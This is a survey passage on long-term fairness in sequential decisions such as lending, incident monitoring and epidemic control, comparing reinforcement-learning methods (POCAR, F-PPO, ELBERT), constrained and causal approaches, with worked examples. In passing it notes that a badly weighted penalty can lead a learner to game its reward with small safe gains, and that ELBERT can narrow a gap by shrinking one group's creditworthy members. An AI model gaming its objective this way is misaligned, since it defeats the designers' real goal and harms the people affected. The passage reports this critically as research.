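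The outcome can differ if only the top students at each college are role models. The most prestigious college admits extra applicants from the under-represented group, which leaves fewer of the group's strong applicants for the other colleges. Most of the top students at those colleges then come from the majority. Puranik and colleagues prove that the group's share of applicants can shrink towards zero in this case, even though every college is trying to raise it. In their experiments, a central coordinator that maximised the colleges' combined objective could prevent the decline. Their model has no profits, so it doesn't give a price of fairness, but it shows that a policy that works for one institution may fail when several adopt it separately.

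Even a lender without competitors can fail if its early losses are too large. Jabbari and Wang acknowledge that their conclusion holds only if the lender can absorb the initial loss, but their model sets no limit on how much it can lose. Policies with long-term goals are also not always profitable. In a lending simulation in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023), a policy aimed at raising qualification ended with a small cumulative loss, because its designers had required only that the lender roughly break even in the long run.

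The Mexican bank is a real case of a lender that gave up on its card. The card accounted for about 15% of all first-time formal loans in the country in 2010. But revenue from new customers was low and hard to predict, and cutting the interest rate from 45% to 15% did not reduce default among the newest customers. According to Castellanos and colleagues, the bank never made the card profitable and had stopped issuing it by 2010.

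## Reinforcement learning with fairness penalties, tested in three simulations

A lender that invests in riskier applicants needs to know which early losses it will earn back. Jabbari and Wang could work this out because their model specifies how repayment changes scores. Reinforcement learning algorithms don't need such a formula, only an environment in which to try out decisions. Since 2022, several research groups have modified these algorithms to also reduce disparity. Many of their tests use the same three simulations of bank loans, incident monitoring and an epidemic.

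### Learning from advantages

Most of these methods build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm from 2017. PPO relies on the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than what the policy usually does in the same state:

Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s. V(s) is the average of Q over all actions, weighted by how often the policy takes them.

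In the two-round example, a loan to the applicant who repays with probability 0.75 loses 0.25 now but brings in 0.375 on average in the next round. Without discounting, approval is worth 0.125 and refusal 0. If the policy approves half of such applicants, V is 0.0625, so approval has an advantage of +0.0625 and refusal one of −0.0625. PPO therefore makes approval more likely. The program has to estimate these values from simulated rounds, and it uses a neural network to predict V.

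Because the estimates are noisy, PPO limits the size of each update. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. PPO maximises the average of

min( r · Adv, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Adv )

where clip(...) holds r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of approval from 0.50 to 0.60 improves this objective, but raising it further brings no extra gain.

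The simplest way to add fairness is to subtract a penalty for disparity from the reward. Yu and colleagues object that the designer must then decide how much reward to subtract for a given disparity. If the penalty is badly chosen, the program may maximize its reward by collecting small, safe rewards and never achieving the actual goal.

### How POCAR penalises disparity

POCAR leaves the reward alone and changes the advantage. Let Dₜ be the disparity in decisions up to round t, and ω the disparity that the designer tolerates. POCAR replaces the advantage with

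β₀ · Adv(sₜ, aₜ) + β₁ · min(0, ω − Dₜ) + β₂ · min(0, Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

and drops the last term when Dₜ is within the tolerance. The β₁ term is negative whenever disparity is too high. The β₂ term is negative when disparity is too high and still rising. Yu and colleagues took the idea from control theory, where similar terms pull a system back towards a stable point.

Suppose that ω is 0.05 and disparity is now 0.20. Approving the applicant above would lower it to 0.19, and refusing would raise it to 0.21. With β₀ = 1 and β₁ = β₂ = 0.5, the advantages change as follows:

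| | Approve | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Original advantage | +0.0625 | −0.0625 |
| Disparity too high (β₁ term) | −0.075 | −0.075 |
| Disparity rising (β₂ term) | 0 | −0.005 |
| Modified advantage | −0.0125 | −0.1425 |

Only the β₂ term favours one action over the other. The β₁ term is the same for both, because past disparity doesn't depend on the next decision. Adding such a term is known to leave the average direction of the update unchanged, although PPO's clipping gives it some influence. Most of the penalty's effect on the policy therefore comes from the β₂ term, which covers only one round ahead. Xu and colleagues criticise POCAR for this, since a decision can also affect disparity much later.

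Yu and colleagues compared POCAR with ordinary PPO, PPO with a fairness penalty in its reward, hand-written rules, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a slower method that treats fairness as a constraint. In a monitoring task with 6 units of attention for 10 sites, POCAR and CPO were about equally fair, and POCAR-style training was two to three times faster. In the lending simulation, the fairest policy was a hand-written equal opportunity rule with access to the true repayment probabilities, but POCAR earned more. CPO was among the fairest lenders but made no profit. In the epidemic simulation, POCAR did no better than PPO with the fairness penalty.

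Yu and colleagues conclude that these methods can often raise utility and fairness together. But in the monitoring task, their evaluation reward includes the fairness term, so a program that ignores fairness automatically scores lower. In lending, ordinary PPO earned less than POCAR, so PPO had not found the most profitable policy. Yu and colleagues note that profits roughly followed the number of loans, so the fairness terms may have helped by making the program less cautious.

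### F-PPO: separate mechanisms for the short and the long term

POCAR targets disparity in decisions. Hu and colleagues also wanted to bring the groups' scores together, and their method, F-PPO, pursues the two aims separately. Each training iteration has four steps:

1. The current policy makes a run of decisions.
2. The program switches some of them to fairer ones ("action massaging").
3. It adjusts the advantages according to whether the groups' scores are converging.
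4. It updates the policy with PPO.

In step 2, the program replaces the action aₜ with the action a′ that gives the smallest short-term disparity, subject to

| π(aₜ | sₜ) − π(a′ | sₜ) | < τ

This condition restricts switching to cases where the policy gives the two decisions similar probabilities. Suppose τ = 0.2. If the policy approves an applicant with probability 0.55, the probabilities of approval and refusal differ by 0.10, so the program may switch the decision. If it approves with probability 0.90, the difference is 0.80 and the decision stands. Hu and colleagues reason that switching a low-confidence decision reduces utility only slightly.

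In their lending test, however, τ grows during training. Under the published settings, it is zero until iteration 17, reaches 0.5 at about iteration 63 and exceeds 0.99 by iteration 350. The program can then overrule a policy that is 99% sure of its decision, so action massaging becomes close to a hard rule.

PPO learns from the switched actions as if the policy had chosen them, which teaches the policy to choose them itself. The usual derivation of the update assumes that actions follow the policy's own probabilities, so the switches can bias the update. Hu and colleagues argue that no statistical correction is needed, but they acknowledge that too many switches make training unstable.

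For long-term fairness, let Wₜ be the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' recent score distributions, which Hu and colleagues chose because a small distance limits later gaps in decisions. Step 3 adds λRₜ to the advantage, where

Rₜ = max(0, Wₜ − Wₜ₊₁) if short-term disparity is at most δ

Rₜ = min(0, Wₜ − Wₜ₊₁) if short-term disparity is above δ

This gives four cases:

| | Scores move closer together | Scores move further apart |
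|---|---|---|
| Short-term disparity at most δ | Advantage rises | No change |
| Short-term disparity above δ | No change | Advantage falls |

When short-term and long-term fairness conflict, F-PPO does not adjust the advantage, which then reflects only utility. Hu and colleagues set λ = 1 and δ = 0.05 in lending. With these values, if the equal opportunity gap is 0.03 and the Wasserstein distance falls from 1.20 to 1.15, the advantage rises by 0.05. If the gap is 0.08, the same fall in distance leaves the advantage unchanged.

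Although this term is meant to promote long-term fairness, it also covers only one round ahead. It is not part of the reward, so Q and V do not include its future values. A decision that widens the score gap now but narrows it ten rounds later gets no credit for the later improvement.

### Bank loans

Hu and colleagues tested F-PPO in simulators from the same family as Google's ML-fairness-gym. They compared it with ordinary PPO, POCAR (which they call A-PPO) and one other policy that varied with the task. In each test, they trained the learned policies, then evaluated them in a separate run. They report the results mainly as graphs, so the comparisons below are mostly rankings.

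In the lending simulation, one applicant arrives at each step, equally likely to come from either group, with a credit score on a short scale. If the applicant repays, a small part of their group's score distribution moves up one level, and if they default, a small part moves down one level. The bank's reward is its change in profit. Short-term disparity is the equal opportunity gap and long-term disparity is the Wasserstein distance, both measured over the last 300 steps. The additional baseline is a bank that maximises profit subject to equal opportunity at every step.

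All four policies earned similar rewards. The equal opportunity bank, POCAR and F-PPO kept short-term disparity below 0.1, while PPO's was much larger. F-PPO had the smallest distance between the groups' scores throughout, and that distance kept shrinking. POCAR had the largest distance, which grew over time.

POCAR had no information about the distance between the groups' scores, so the drift doesn't mean it failed at its task. The result shows that a program can plan for long-term profit, keep its decisions fair and still let the groups drift apart. Since the rewards were similar, a bank in this simulation could have avoided the drift at little cost.

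### Attention allocation

In the second simulation, an agency divides a fixed number of attention units among several locations at each step. Incidents occur at random, and each unit can catch one incident at its location. A location's incident rate rises when it gets no attention, at a speed that differs between locations, and otherwise falls in proportion to the number of units it gets. The reward increases with the number of incidents caught and decreases with the number missed.

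Hu and colleagues define short-term fairness as demographic parity, so each of K locations should receive 1/K of the attention within the window. Long-term fairness concerns how evenly incidents are spread across locations. They also compare their method with a "CPO agent", which they describe as a human-designed policy that aims to discover the most incidents. In the paper by Yu and colleagues, CPO is a learning method and that description fits a greedy rule, so it is unclear which policy Hu and colleagues tested.

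F-PPO had the best long-term fairness, with relatively low short-term disparity and high reward. POCAR had the best short-term fairness but was among the worst on long-term fairness and reward.

The two kinds of fairness conflict because of how incident rates change. If every location gets the same positive number of units, every rate falls by the same amount, so the differences remain until the rates approach zero. To even out the rates, the agency has to send more units to the locations with the highest rates, which violates demographic parity.

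### Epidemic control

The third simulation follows a disease through a social network in which each person is susceptible, infected or recovered. At each step, the decision-maker can vaccinate one person, who becomes immune if still susceptible. The risk of infection grows with the number of infected neighbours. If each one passes on the disease with probability 0.5, a person with two infected neighbours has a 75% chance of catching it. The reward is the share of people who are not infected.

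The groups are two communities within the network, found by an algorithm that removes the links connecting them. Short-term fairness compares vaccine doses per new infection in each community, and long-term fairness compares the communities' health. The additional comparison method is Max, a greedy rule that vaccinates the person with the most infected neighbours.

Over 200 evaluation runs, the greedy rule earned the most and was the least fair. POCAR was the fairest in the short term and earned the least. F-PPO was the fairest in the long term, and it was far fairer in the short term than the greedy rule or PPO.

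POCAR's reward is probably low partly because its fairness measure ties doses to past infections. A dose may prevent more infections if it goes to someone who would otherwise spread the disease, regardless of that person's community.

The greedy rule also earned more reward than PPO, even though PPO was trained only to maximize reward. Using PPO as the baseline would therefore underestimate the reward lost to fairness.

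### ELBERT: penalising a ratio

Xu and colleagues designed their method, ELBERT, to equalise the groups' long-term benefit rates, the pooled ratios described earlier. They call the top of the ratio "supply" and the bottom "demand". In lending, these are the future repayers approved and the future repayers who apply, and in the epidemic they are vaccine doses and new infections. For two groups, the program maximises

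total reward − α · (rate_A − rate_B)²

PPO cannot handle this objective directly. Its advantage estimates need quantities that add up over rounds, and a ratio of two totals doesn't. Supply and demand do add up, however, so Xu and colleagues estimate a separate advantage for each and combine them with the quotient rule from calculus. Group A's contribution to the modified advantage is

−2α · (rate_A − rate_B) · [ Adv_supply / demand_A − supply_A · Adv_demand / demand_A² ]

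Unlike the extra terms in POCAR and F-PPO, these advantages take in the effects of a decision on all later rounds.

Suppose 100 people in group A would repay and the lender approves 40 of them, while it approves 80% of those who would repay in group B. A decision that adds one approved repayer in A earns a bonus of 0.008α. A decision that leaves A with one fewer future repayer, without changing the number approved, also earns a bonus of 0.0032α. The lender can therefore narrow the gap by reducing the number of creditworthy people in A. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and offer an extra term that discourages it. In their lending test, which did not use that term, the number of creditworthy people in the disadvantaged group fell only mildly.

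ELBERT reduced disparity in that test to 0.02, which Xu and colleagues report as 87.5% below ordinary PPO and over 75% below POCAR. These figures imply a disparity of about 0.16 for PPO and above 0.08 for POCAR. In the epidemic simulation, ELBERT reduced disparity to 0.01 while earning the same reward as PPO. Adding a penalty to the reward also reduced disparity to 0.01, but the policy earned much less reward.

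In incident monitoring, ELBERT had the highest reward and the lowest disparity, measured as the gap between locations in the share of incidents discovered. But the gap narrowed largely because incidents became more frequent in the advantaged location and less frequent in the disadvantaged one, so part of the improvement came from making the advantaged location worse off.

The epidemic and monitoring results come from harder versions of the simulations. In the original monitoring task, PPO had a disparity of only about 0.05 without any fairness term, so the task was hardly useful for comparing methods. In the original epidemic simulation, ELBERT, POCAR and the reward penalty were almost equally fair. Xu and colleagues made the epidemic harder by letting recovered people become susceptible again. For monitoring, they raised the number of attention units from 6 to 30 and made incident rates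 rise faster than they fall.

Xu and colleagues also varied the penalty weight α. A larger α increased the reward in lending and, slightly, in the harder monitoring task. It reduced the reward in both versions of the epidemic and made no difference in the original monitoring task. They infer that whether fairness reduces utility depends on the environment. The increases must come from better training, since a fairness requirement can't raise the highest attainable reward.

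### POCAR's results in three papers

POCAR appears in all three sets of tests, with very different results:

| | Yu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues (harder versions of the last two tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Earned more than the equal opportunity rule, somewhat less fair | Fair decisions, similar reward, growing score gap | Over four times ELBERT's disparity |
| Incident monitoring | Among the best on reward and fairness | Best short-term fairness, reward among the worst | Less fair than ELBERT, lower reward |
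| Epidemic | Among the best on reward and fairness | Best short-term fairness, lowest reward | Relatively large disparity, lower reward than ELBERT |

The papers differ in their fairness measures, simulator settings and penalty weights. For example, Yu and colleagues gave each of POCAR's two fairness terms a weight of 0.5 in lending, while Xu and colleagues used 0.25. In each paper, the new method was among the best. Researchers usually have more reason to tune their own method than its rivals, so these rankings are weaker evidence than an independent comparison.

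### Constraints at every step

A penalty discourages disparity but does not rule it out. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022) instead require demographic parity or equal opportunity at every step. They look for the policy with the highest total reward among those that comply.

The program runs in episodes with a fixed number of steps. It counts how often each decision led to each next state, uses the counts to estimate how the population changes, and solves for the best fair policy. The early estimates are poor, so the program allows some disparity at first and tightens the limit as data accumulate. It also adds a bonus for decisions it has rarely tried.

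Deng and colleagues prove that, with high probability and after enough episodes, disparity shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−1/3), where k is the number of episodes. Halving it therefore takes about eight times as many episodes. The shortfall in reward also vanishes eventually, but more slowly for longer episodes.

To learn about every kind of applicant, the lender must approve each kind with some minimum probability. Deng and colleagues suggest k^(−1/3) in episode k, which is 10% in episode 1,000 and 1.6% in episode 262,144. In the running example, a loan to someone who repays with probability 0.20 loses 3 on average, so a 10% minimum costs the lender an average of 0.30 per such applicant.

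The proof also assumes that the best fair policy sometimes approves and sometimes refuses applicants of every kind, which excludes threshold policies. The training data must also include the outcome for every applicant, including those the lender refused.

In a simulation based on the 2003 American credit scores, with five score levels and eight steps per episode, the method produced less disparity than a penalty did at the same reward, and its results varied less between runs. The lender was prejudiced by design, earning nine times as much from a repaid loan in one group as from an equally good loan in the other.

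Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't solve the problem of long-term well-being, which they attribute to a mismatch between the institution's reward and what is good for the group.

### Learning without knowing how people respond

*Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) considers a decision-maker who cannot practise in a simulator and must learn from live decisions. The state is the make-up of the whole population, and the action is a pair of cut-offs, one for each group. The decision-maker aims to minimise total loss while keeping total disparity within a limit.

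Two quantities measure how far the learner falls short. Regret is the extra loss compared with the best fair policy, and distortion is the amount by which total disparity exceeds the limit. For their algorithm, L-UCBFair, Yin and colleagues prove that with high probability both grow no faster than

H² · √(d³K)

apart from constants and a logarithmic factor. Here K is the number of episodes, H the number of steps in each, and d the number of features that describe the population and the decision. The total shortfall keeps growing, but the average per episode shrinks, and halving it takes four times as many episodes.

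The guarantee becomes informative only after a very large number of episodes. Regret over K episodes of H steps can never exceed HK, because the loss per step is at most 1. If the constants are set to 1, the bound falls below HK only when K is greater than H²d³, where d is the number of features. With 150 steps per episode, as in one of the paper's experiments, and 10 features, this takes more than 22.5 million episodes.

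Distortion is also a total over the whole run, so very fair episodes can offset unfair ones. The proof requires both the rewards and the changes in the population to be linear in the d features. In the experiments, Yin and colleagues trained a neural network in advance to find features that roughly satisfied this condition.

They also tested R-TD3, a more flexible method without guarantees. At step t of H, it gives disparity a weight of t/H and loss a weight of 1 − t/H. In a run of 150 steps, disparity therefore has a weight of 20% at step 30 and 80% at step 120. The program can make unequal decisions early on if they lead to a more equal population later.

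L-UCBFair and R-TD3 did better than short-sighted policies in simulations, including one based on the Adult dataset of American census records. The task was to approve as many qualified people as possible under demographic parity. The short-sighted policies drove the groups' qualification rates apart, and one that included a fairness penalty violated parity more and more over time. L-UCBFair and R-TD3 raised qualification rates in both groups and had lower average losses.

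This task's measure of utility is unusual because it does not penalize approving an unqualified person. The best short-sighted policy would therefore approve everybody, which also satisfies demographic parity. A lender that loses money on defaults would not start out approving so many people. In a second, fully synthetic population, higher approval rates reduced later qualification, so L-UCBFair did better by giving up some approvals at first.

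Yin and colleagues measured the trade-off between fairness and utility more directly by running R-TD3 with and without its disparity term. The reward also gave credit for refusing unqualified people, at 0.8 times the credit for approving qualified ones. The disparity term reduced total disparity over 150 steps by moving the groups towards equal qualification, but it increased total loss. They report these results as maps over different starting populations and do not give a single figure for the trade-off.

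When the aim was equal qualification rates, R-TD3 had a lower average loss than L-UCBFair, the method with a guarantee.

### Choosing the weights

Yu and colleagues criticised reward penalties because the designer has to choose the weights in advance, but POCAR has the same problem. Its weights (β₀, β₁, β₂) were 1, 0.5 and 0.5 in lending, 0.6, 0.15 and 0.25 in the epidemic, and 0.05, 0.32 and 0.63 in incident monitoring. The incident-monitoring weights are not directly comparable with the others, because Yu and colleagues rescaled the terms only in the first two tasks. A regulator or an applicant could not easily assess what any of these weights means.

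F-PPO has even more settings. Hu and colleagues used λ = 1 in lending and 0.25 in the epidemic. The limit for switching decisions rose almost to 1 in lending, stayed at 0.08 in incident monitoring and stopped at 0.35 in the epidemic. ELBERT's α ranged from 10 to 200,000, and Xu and colleagues found that too large a value could increase disparity again.

Researchers can try many settings in a simulator, but a lender cannot restart its customers' credit histories for each trial. It would have to tune the penalty weights on a model of its customers, and those weights might not work when real customers respond differently.

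*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* proposes changing the task without changing the learning algorithm. Before the program learns a policy, the method adjusts the rewards and observed scores until the two groups look alike in the data the program receives. Ordinary training on the altered task should then produce a fair policy. The paper compares this to regulation, which changes a bank's incentives without rewriting its software. It reports better results than earlier methods in simulations of lending and college admissions.

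The approach still needs a weight for the reward correction. It also defines demographic parity as equal expected returns from the two groups, and in lending the return is the bank's profit. Equal profits do not imply equal approval rates, because a bank can earn as much from many loans with small margins as from a few with large margins.

### Learning on real people

Training on real decisions is a bigger obstacle to using these methods than computing time. In a lending simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, 500,000 training steps took about 7.3 minutes with PPO, 7.8 with POCAR and 13.7 with ELBERT. But each step is a decision about a person, and Xu and colleagues trained their lending policies for 2 million steps. A bank with 10,000 applicants a month would need almost 17 years to make that many decisions. A new program's early decisions are also close to random, so many applicants would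 be given loans they could not repay or be wrongly refused.

Training in a simulator avoids this harm, but the quality of the policy then depends on the accuracy of the simulator. The lending simulations above describe an applicant by little more than a group and a score, and default depends only on the score. They also give the fairness methods data on whether refused applicants would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues found that POCAR and ELBERT did little to reduce disparity without that information.

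Hu and colleagues wanted F-PPO to guarantee short-term fairness both during and after training, and their tests showed that the long-term fairness term alone could not do this. But action massaging begins only after 17 iterations in the lending simulation and 50 in the epidemic simulation, so it does not protect short-term fairness at the start of training, when the policy is least reliable.

An older result suggests that a strict fairness guarantee from the start of learning may be impractical. In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016) studied a rule that forbids a learner from ever favouring an action over one with a higher long-term reward. The best policy satisfies this rule, but a learner can't favour either of two actions until it knows which is better. They proved that finding even a reasonably good policy can then take time that grows exponentially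 with the number of states. An approximate version of the rule avoids this exponential growth. The rule does not compare groups, so the proof doesn't carry over directly to demographic parity or equal opportunity.

Yin and colleagues accept that only deployment on real populations could truly validate methods that learn from live decisions, and that this may be ethically fraught. They add that a decision-maker would struggle to justify temporary unfairness to the people affected, especially when the mathematical guarantees rest on assumptions that may not hold.

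## Methods that model how decisions change people

A lender can avoid learning by trial and error on its customers by first using past records to estimate how credit scores change after a repaid loan, a default or a refusal. It then predicts how each possible policy would affect the two groups and picks the one with the best predicted results. Only the chosen policy affects real people, but the prediction fails if the estimates are poor or if people later respond differently.

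### Short-term and long-term fairness as causal paths

Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, describe lending with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. An applicant's group affects their first score. In each round, the group and the score affect the decision, and the score and the decision affect the next score. Hu and Zhang, who later developed F-PPO with Lear, assign the two kinds of fairness to different paths through this graph:

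- Short-term fairness concerns the arrow from the group straight to the decision. To measure it, take one set of applicants and count how many decisions would change if only their group label changed.
- Long-term fairness concerns the paths that run from the group through scores and earlier decisions to the decision in the last round. To measure it, compare people who start with group A's scores and people who start with group B's, while the lender treats all of them as members of A.

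These measures can contradict the usual ones. Suppose scores in group A are spread evenly between 500 and 700, and scores in group B between 600 and 800. With cut-offs of 600 for A and 700 for B, the lender approves half of each group, so demographic parity holds exactly. But if A's members were relabelled as B, the lender would approve none of them, which is a short-term gap of 50 percentage points. Under A's cut-off, it would approve all of B and half of A, so the long-term gap is also 50 points, but in the opposite direction, and the two cancel out in the approval rates.

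The modeller can also exclude a difference between the groups from long-term unfairness if the attribute that differs is a legitimate basis for decisions and only outside factors change it. People may disagree about which attributes qualify.

To find a policy, Hu and Zhang minimise a weighted sum of the lender's prediction errors, the long-term gap and the short-term gap:

1. They train a policy on the historical data.
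2. They simulate how people's features would develop under that policy.
3. They retrain it, measuring the fairness gaps on the simulated people.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the policy stops changing.

The error term always uses the original data. The method therefore predicts how a policy affects fairness, but not whether the policy creates better or worse customers for the lender.

### What it cost in accuracy

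Hu and Zhang tested the method on two datasets. The first contains 5,000 invented loan applicants over five rounds. For the second, they took 3,000 people from a Taiwanese credit card dataset, described by two past payment amounts, and simulated what happens to them over four rounds. They compared the method with three models that treat the records from all rounds as one batch. They measured utility by accuracy, the share of decisions that match whether the person would repay. The table gives average accuracy over all rounds and the two gaps in the last round, in percentage points.

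| Policy | Accuracy, invented data | Short-term gap | Long-term gap | Accuracy, card data | Short-term gap | Long-term gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 91% | 17.4 | 34.0 | 83% | 1.2 | 43.3 |
| Demographic parity | 72% | 23.2 | 48.1 | 84% | 6.9 | 39.7 |
| Equal opportunity | 81% | 2.0 | 35.2 | 82% | 7.8 | 29.5 |
| Hu and Zhang | 74% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 67% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The long-term gap grew in every round under the three comparison policies and shrank under the new one. On the card data, the new policy started with the largest long-term gap, 6.4 points, and took all four rounds to remove it.

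On each dataset, the new policy's accuracy was about a fifth lower than that of the policy without a fairness rule. A coin toss would be right half the time, and the new policy's advantage over a coin toss was 43% smaller on the invented data and 49% smaller on the card data.

The invented data make long-term fairness especially hard to achieve. In each round, one group's features improve by 1.0 and the other's by 0.2, whatever the lender decides, so the comparison policies did not cause all of the growth in their long-term gaps. As the groups drift apart, a fair policy must give equal decisions to people with increasingly different features. It can do this only by giving those features less weight, or by approving or refusing almost everyone, which may be why the new policy's accuracy fell from 80% in the first round to 69% in the fifth. The fairness measure covers only decisions, so the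 groups' features can stay unequal.

Hu and Zhang gave their method the true rule for how features change, and they acknowledge that a causal graph learned from data may add errors. Their proof that retraining converges requires people's features to respond weakly to decisions, and this response must be weaker the more rounds there are. They expect this condition to be hard to meet in practice, although retraining did converge in their experiments when the response was reasonably small. In some causal graphs, the effect along a chosen set of paths cannot be determined from data.

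### Where a gap in qualification gains comes from

In *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, Lear and Zhang (2025) measure how people's qualifications change, rather than the last decision. They consider a policy fair in the long term if members of both groups can expect the same total gain in qualification, a condition called qualification gain parity. Equal gains leave any initial gap in place, so for cases where that gap should count, they add an imaginary earlier round in which the groups were equal. The initial gap then becomes part of the difference in gains.

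They then split the difference between the groups into three parts:

1. The environmental part is the gap that would arise if the lender refused everybody.
2. For the delayed effect, let people's scores move as they would under the policy, but in each round count only the gain they would have made if refused in that round. The change from step 1 is the delayed effect.
3. Now count the gains people actually make. The change from step 2 is the direct effect.

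Suppose that, without a loan, people with scores of 650 or more gain 10 points per round and people below 650 lose 10. A loan adds 50 points to either change. One person in group B starts at 700 and one in group A starts at 620. The lender approves both in each of two rounds.

| | Person in B | Person in A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | +20 | −20 | 40 |
| Delayed effect of the policy | 0 | +20 | −20 |
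| Direct effect of the policy | +100 | +100 | 0 |
| Total gain | +120 | +100 | 20 |

The loans themselves give each person 100 points. But the first loan lifts the person in A from 620 to 660, who then gains 10 points from the environment in the second round instead of losing 10. The delayed effect therefore halves the gap that the environment creates.

Separating the direct, delayed and environmental effects is useful because they need different remedies. Changing who gets a loan alters the direct effect immediately and the delayed effect later, but it cannot alter the environmental effect.

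### Benefit fairness

The direct effect is closely related to benefit fairness, a criterion that Plečko and Bareinboim proposed in 2023. The benefit of a loan is the applicant's expected gain if approved minus the expected gain if refused. Benefit fairness requires that people in different groups who would benefit equally have the same probability of approval.

In the running example, where refusals don't change scores, the benefit of approval is 225ρ − 150 points for an applicant who repays with probability ρ. A lender that approves everyone with ρ = 0.90 and refuses everyone else satisfies benefit fairness. If 80% of group B and 40% of group A repay with that probability, the average direct gain is 42 points in B and 21 in A. The lender could close this gap by refusing half of the applicants in B with ρ = 0.90, but it would then treat people with equal benefits differently.

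Lear and Zhang show that benefit fairness removes the direct gap if each level of benefit is equally common in both groups over the course of the process. Otherwise, benefit fairness and removing the direct gap can conflict. The condition is demanding, because groups with such similar prospects have less need of a long-term fairness rule.

To include benefit fairness in training, the method compares every person in one group with every person in the other and penalises differences in approval probability. Pairs with equal benefits get full weight, and the weight falls as their benefits diverge. Calculating the penalty requires an estimate of how each person's score would change with and without a loan.

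### The lending tests

Lear and Zhang ran their tests in a version of the Google lending simulator in which random drift can also move anyone's score up or down by one level. There were three settings:

- In setting 1, group A starts with lower scores, and repayment probabilities come from the Home Credit dataset.
- Setting 2 has the same starting scores, with repayment probabilities from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender.
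- In setting 3, the groups start equal, but A's scores are more likely to drift down and B's to drift up.

PPO-C, a variant of PPO, penalises the squared gap in qualification gains. A second variant, PPO-Cb, also penalises departures from benefit fairness. Unlike the fairness terms in POCAR and F-PPO, the penalty on qualification gains accounts for all later rounds. The comparison programs were ordinary PPO, POCAR and the long-term part of F-PPO. The results are averages over several training runs, shown mainly as graphs.

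PPO-C earned about as much as the comparison programs. PPO-Cb tended to earn less, although it made a reasonable profit in setting 2, where POCAR did poorly. Both had smaller gaps in qualification gains than the other programs in all three settings, as expected, because only they were trained to reduce that gap. But in settings 1 and 2 with the initial gap included, both also ended with a smaller Wasserstein distance between the groups than F-PPO's long-term part, which was designed to reduce that distance.

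Adding benefit fairness did not make the long-term gap worse. PPO-Cb had a smaller gap in gains than PPO-C in setting 1 and a similar gap in the other two settings. A stronger benefit-fairness penalty also reduced the direct effect. Lower profit therefore seems to be the main drawback of adding this kind of short-term fairness, but Lear and Zhang give no figures from which to calculate the size of the loss.

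During training, the direct effect changed much more than the delayed effect. Lear and Zhang conclude that training is better at reducing the direct effect. The simulator may contribute to this difference, because its drift does not depend on a person's score. In the two-person example, the delayed effect exists only because people with higher scores have better prospects without a loan.

The results also depend on how the tests measure gains. Lear and Zhang assume that progress gets harder at higher levels, so they measure a gain as the difference between the cubes of the scores. Before rescaling, a move from level 5 to level 6 counts for 91 units and a move from level 2 to level 3 counts for 19. If group A is mostly at the lower levels, its members must move up many more levels than B's for the gains to count as equal.

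### Choosing the final state first

In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, Rateike, Valera and Forré first decide what the population should look like once it has stopped changing, then look for a single fixed policy that leads to that state.

A theorem about Markov chains makes this possible. If the policy and people's responses to it stay the same, each group's distribution of scores approaches a single stationary distribution, wherever it starts. The theorem requires that people can eventually move from any score to any other, and that their movements do not follow a fixed cycle. If the lender refused everybody and refusals did not change scores, for example, nobody would move and the initial gap would last forever.

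An invented example with two scores shows how the method works. High scorers repay with probability 0.9 and low scorers with probability 0.6. The lender gains 0.3 from a repaid loan and loses 0.7 on a default, so it expects to earn 0.2 on a high scorer and lose 0.1 on a low scorer. High scorers who default become low scorers. Low scorers who repay become high scorers with probability 0.5 in group B, but only 0.25 in group A. Applicants who are refused a loan keep their scores.

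The lender approves every high scorer and a share a of the low scorers. In group A, 0.6 × 0.25 × a = 0.15a of the low scorers then rise in each round, while 0.1 of the high scorers fall. By the earlier formula for equilibrium rates, the share of high scorers settles at

h* = 0.15a / (0.15a + 0.1)

In group B, 0.3a replaces 0.15a. If the groups are equally large, three possible policies lead to these final states:

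| Low scorers approved in A | Low scorers approved in B | Final share of high scorers in A | Final share of high scorers in B | Final profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 100% | 100% | 60% | 75% | 0.1025 |
| 100% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 0.09 |

The myopic lender in the first row refuses all low scorers and eventually runs out of high scorers, because nobody replaces those who default. The policy in the second row is the most profitable in the long run. If the target is equal shares of high scorers, the lender's best choice is the third row, which lowers B's share to match A's and has a price of fairness of 12%. The lender could instead raise A's share to 75% by approving all of A's low scorers and refusing half of A's high scorers, who cannot default without a loan, but this would reduce its profit to 0.0875.

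Under this fair policy, the next share of high scorers in either group is 0.15 plus 0.75 times the current share. If A starts at 20% and B at 80%, they converge as follows:

| Round | High scorers in A | High scorers in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 30% | 75% |
| 5 | 51% | 65% |
| 10 | 58% | 61% |
| 20 | 60% | 60% |

Each group's distance from 60% shrinks by a quarter per round.

Rateike and colleagues apply the same idea to American credit data with two groups and four score categories, so a policy consists of eight approval probabilities. They mainly look for the policy with the highest final profit that keeps the equal opportunity gap to at most one percentage point. Finding it takes under 10 seconds on a laptop.

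### Comparison with policies that look one round ahead

Rateike and colleagues simulated 200 rounds and compared their permanent policy with models retrained in every round. They trained one of these models to maximize utility alone and the others with an added penalty for violating equal opportunity. A repaid loan was worth 0.2 to the lender and a default −0.8.

The utility-seeking model accumulated the most utility but produced large gaps in equal opportunity and in repayment rates. The two models with a fairness penalty accumulated negative utility, and the fairer of them met equal opportunity by lending to everybody. The long-term policy accumulated less utility than the utility-seeking model, but its utility stayed positive and it produced little unfairness. It also kept the gap in repayment rates small, although that was not part of its target.

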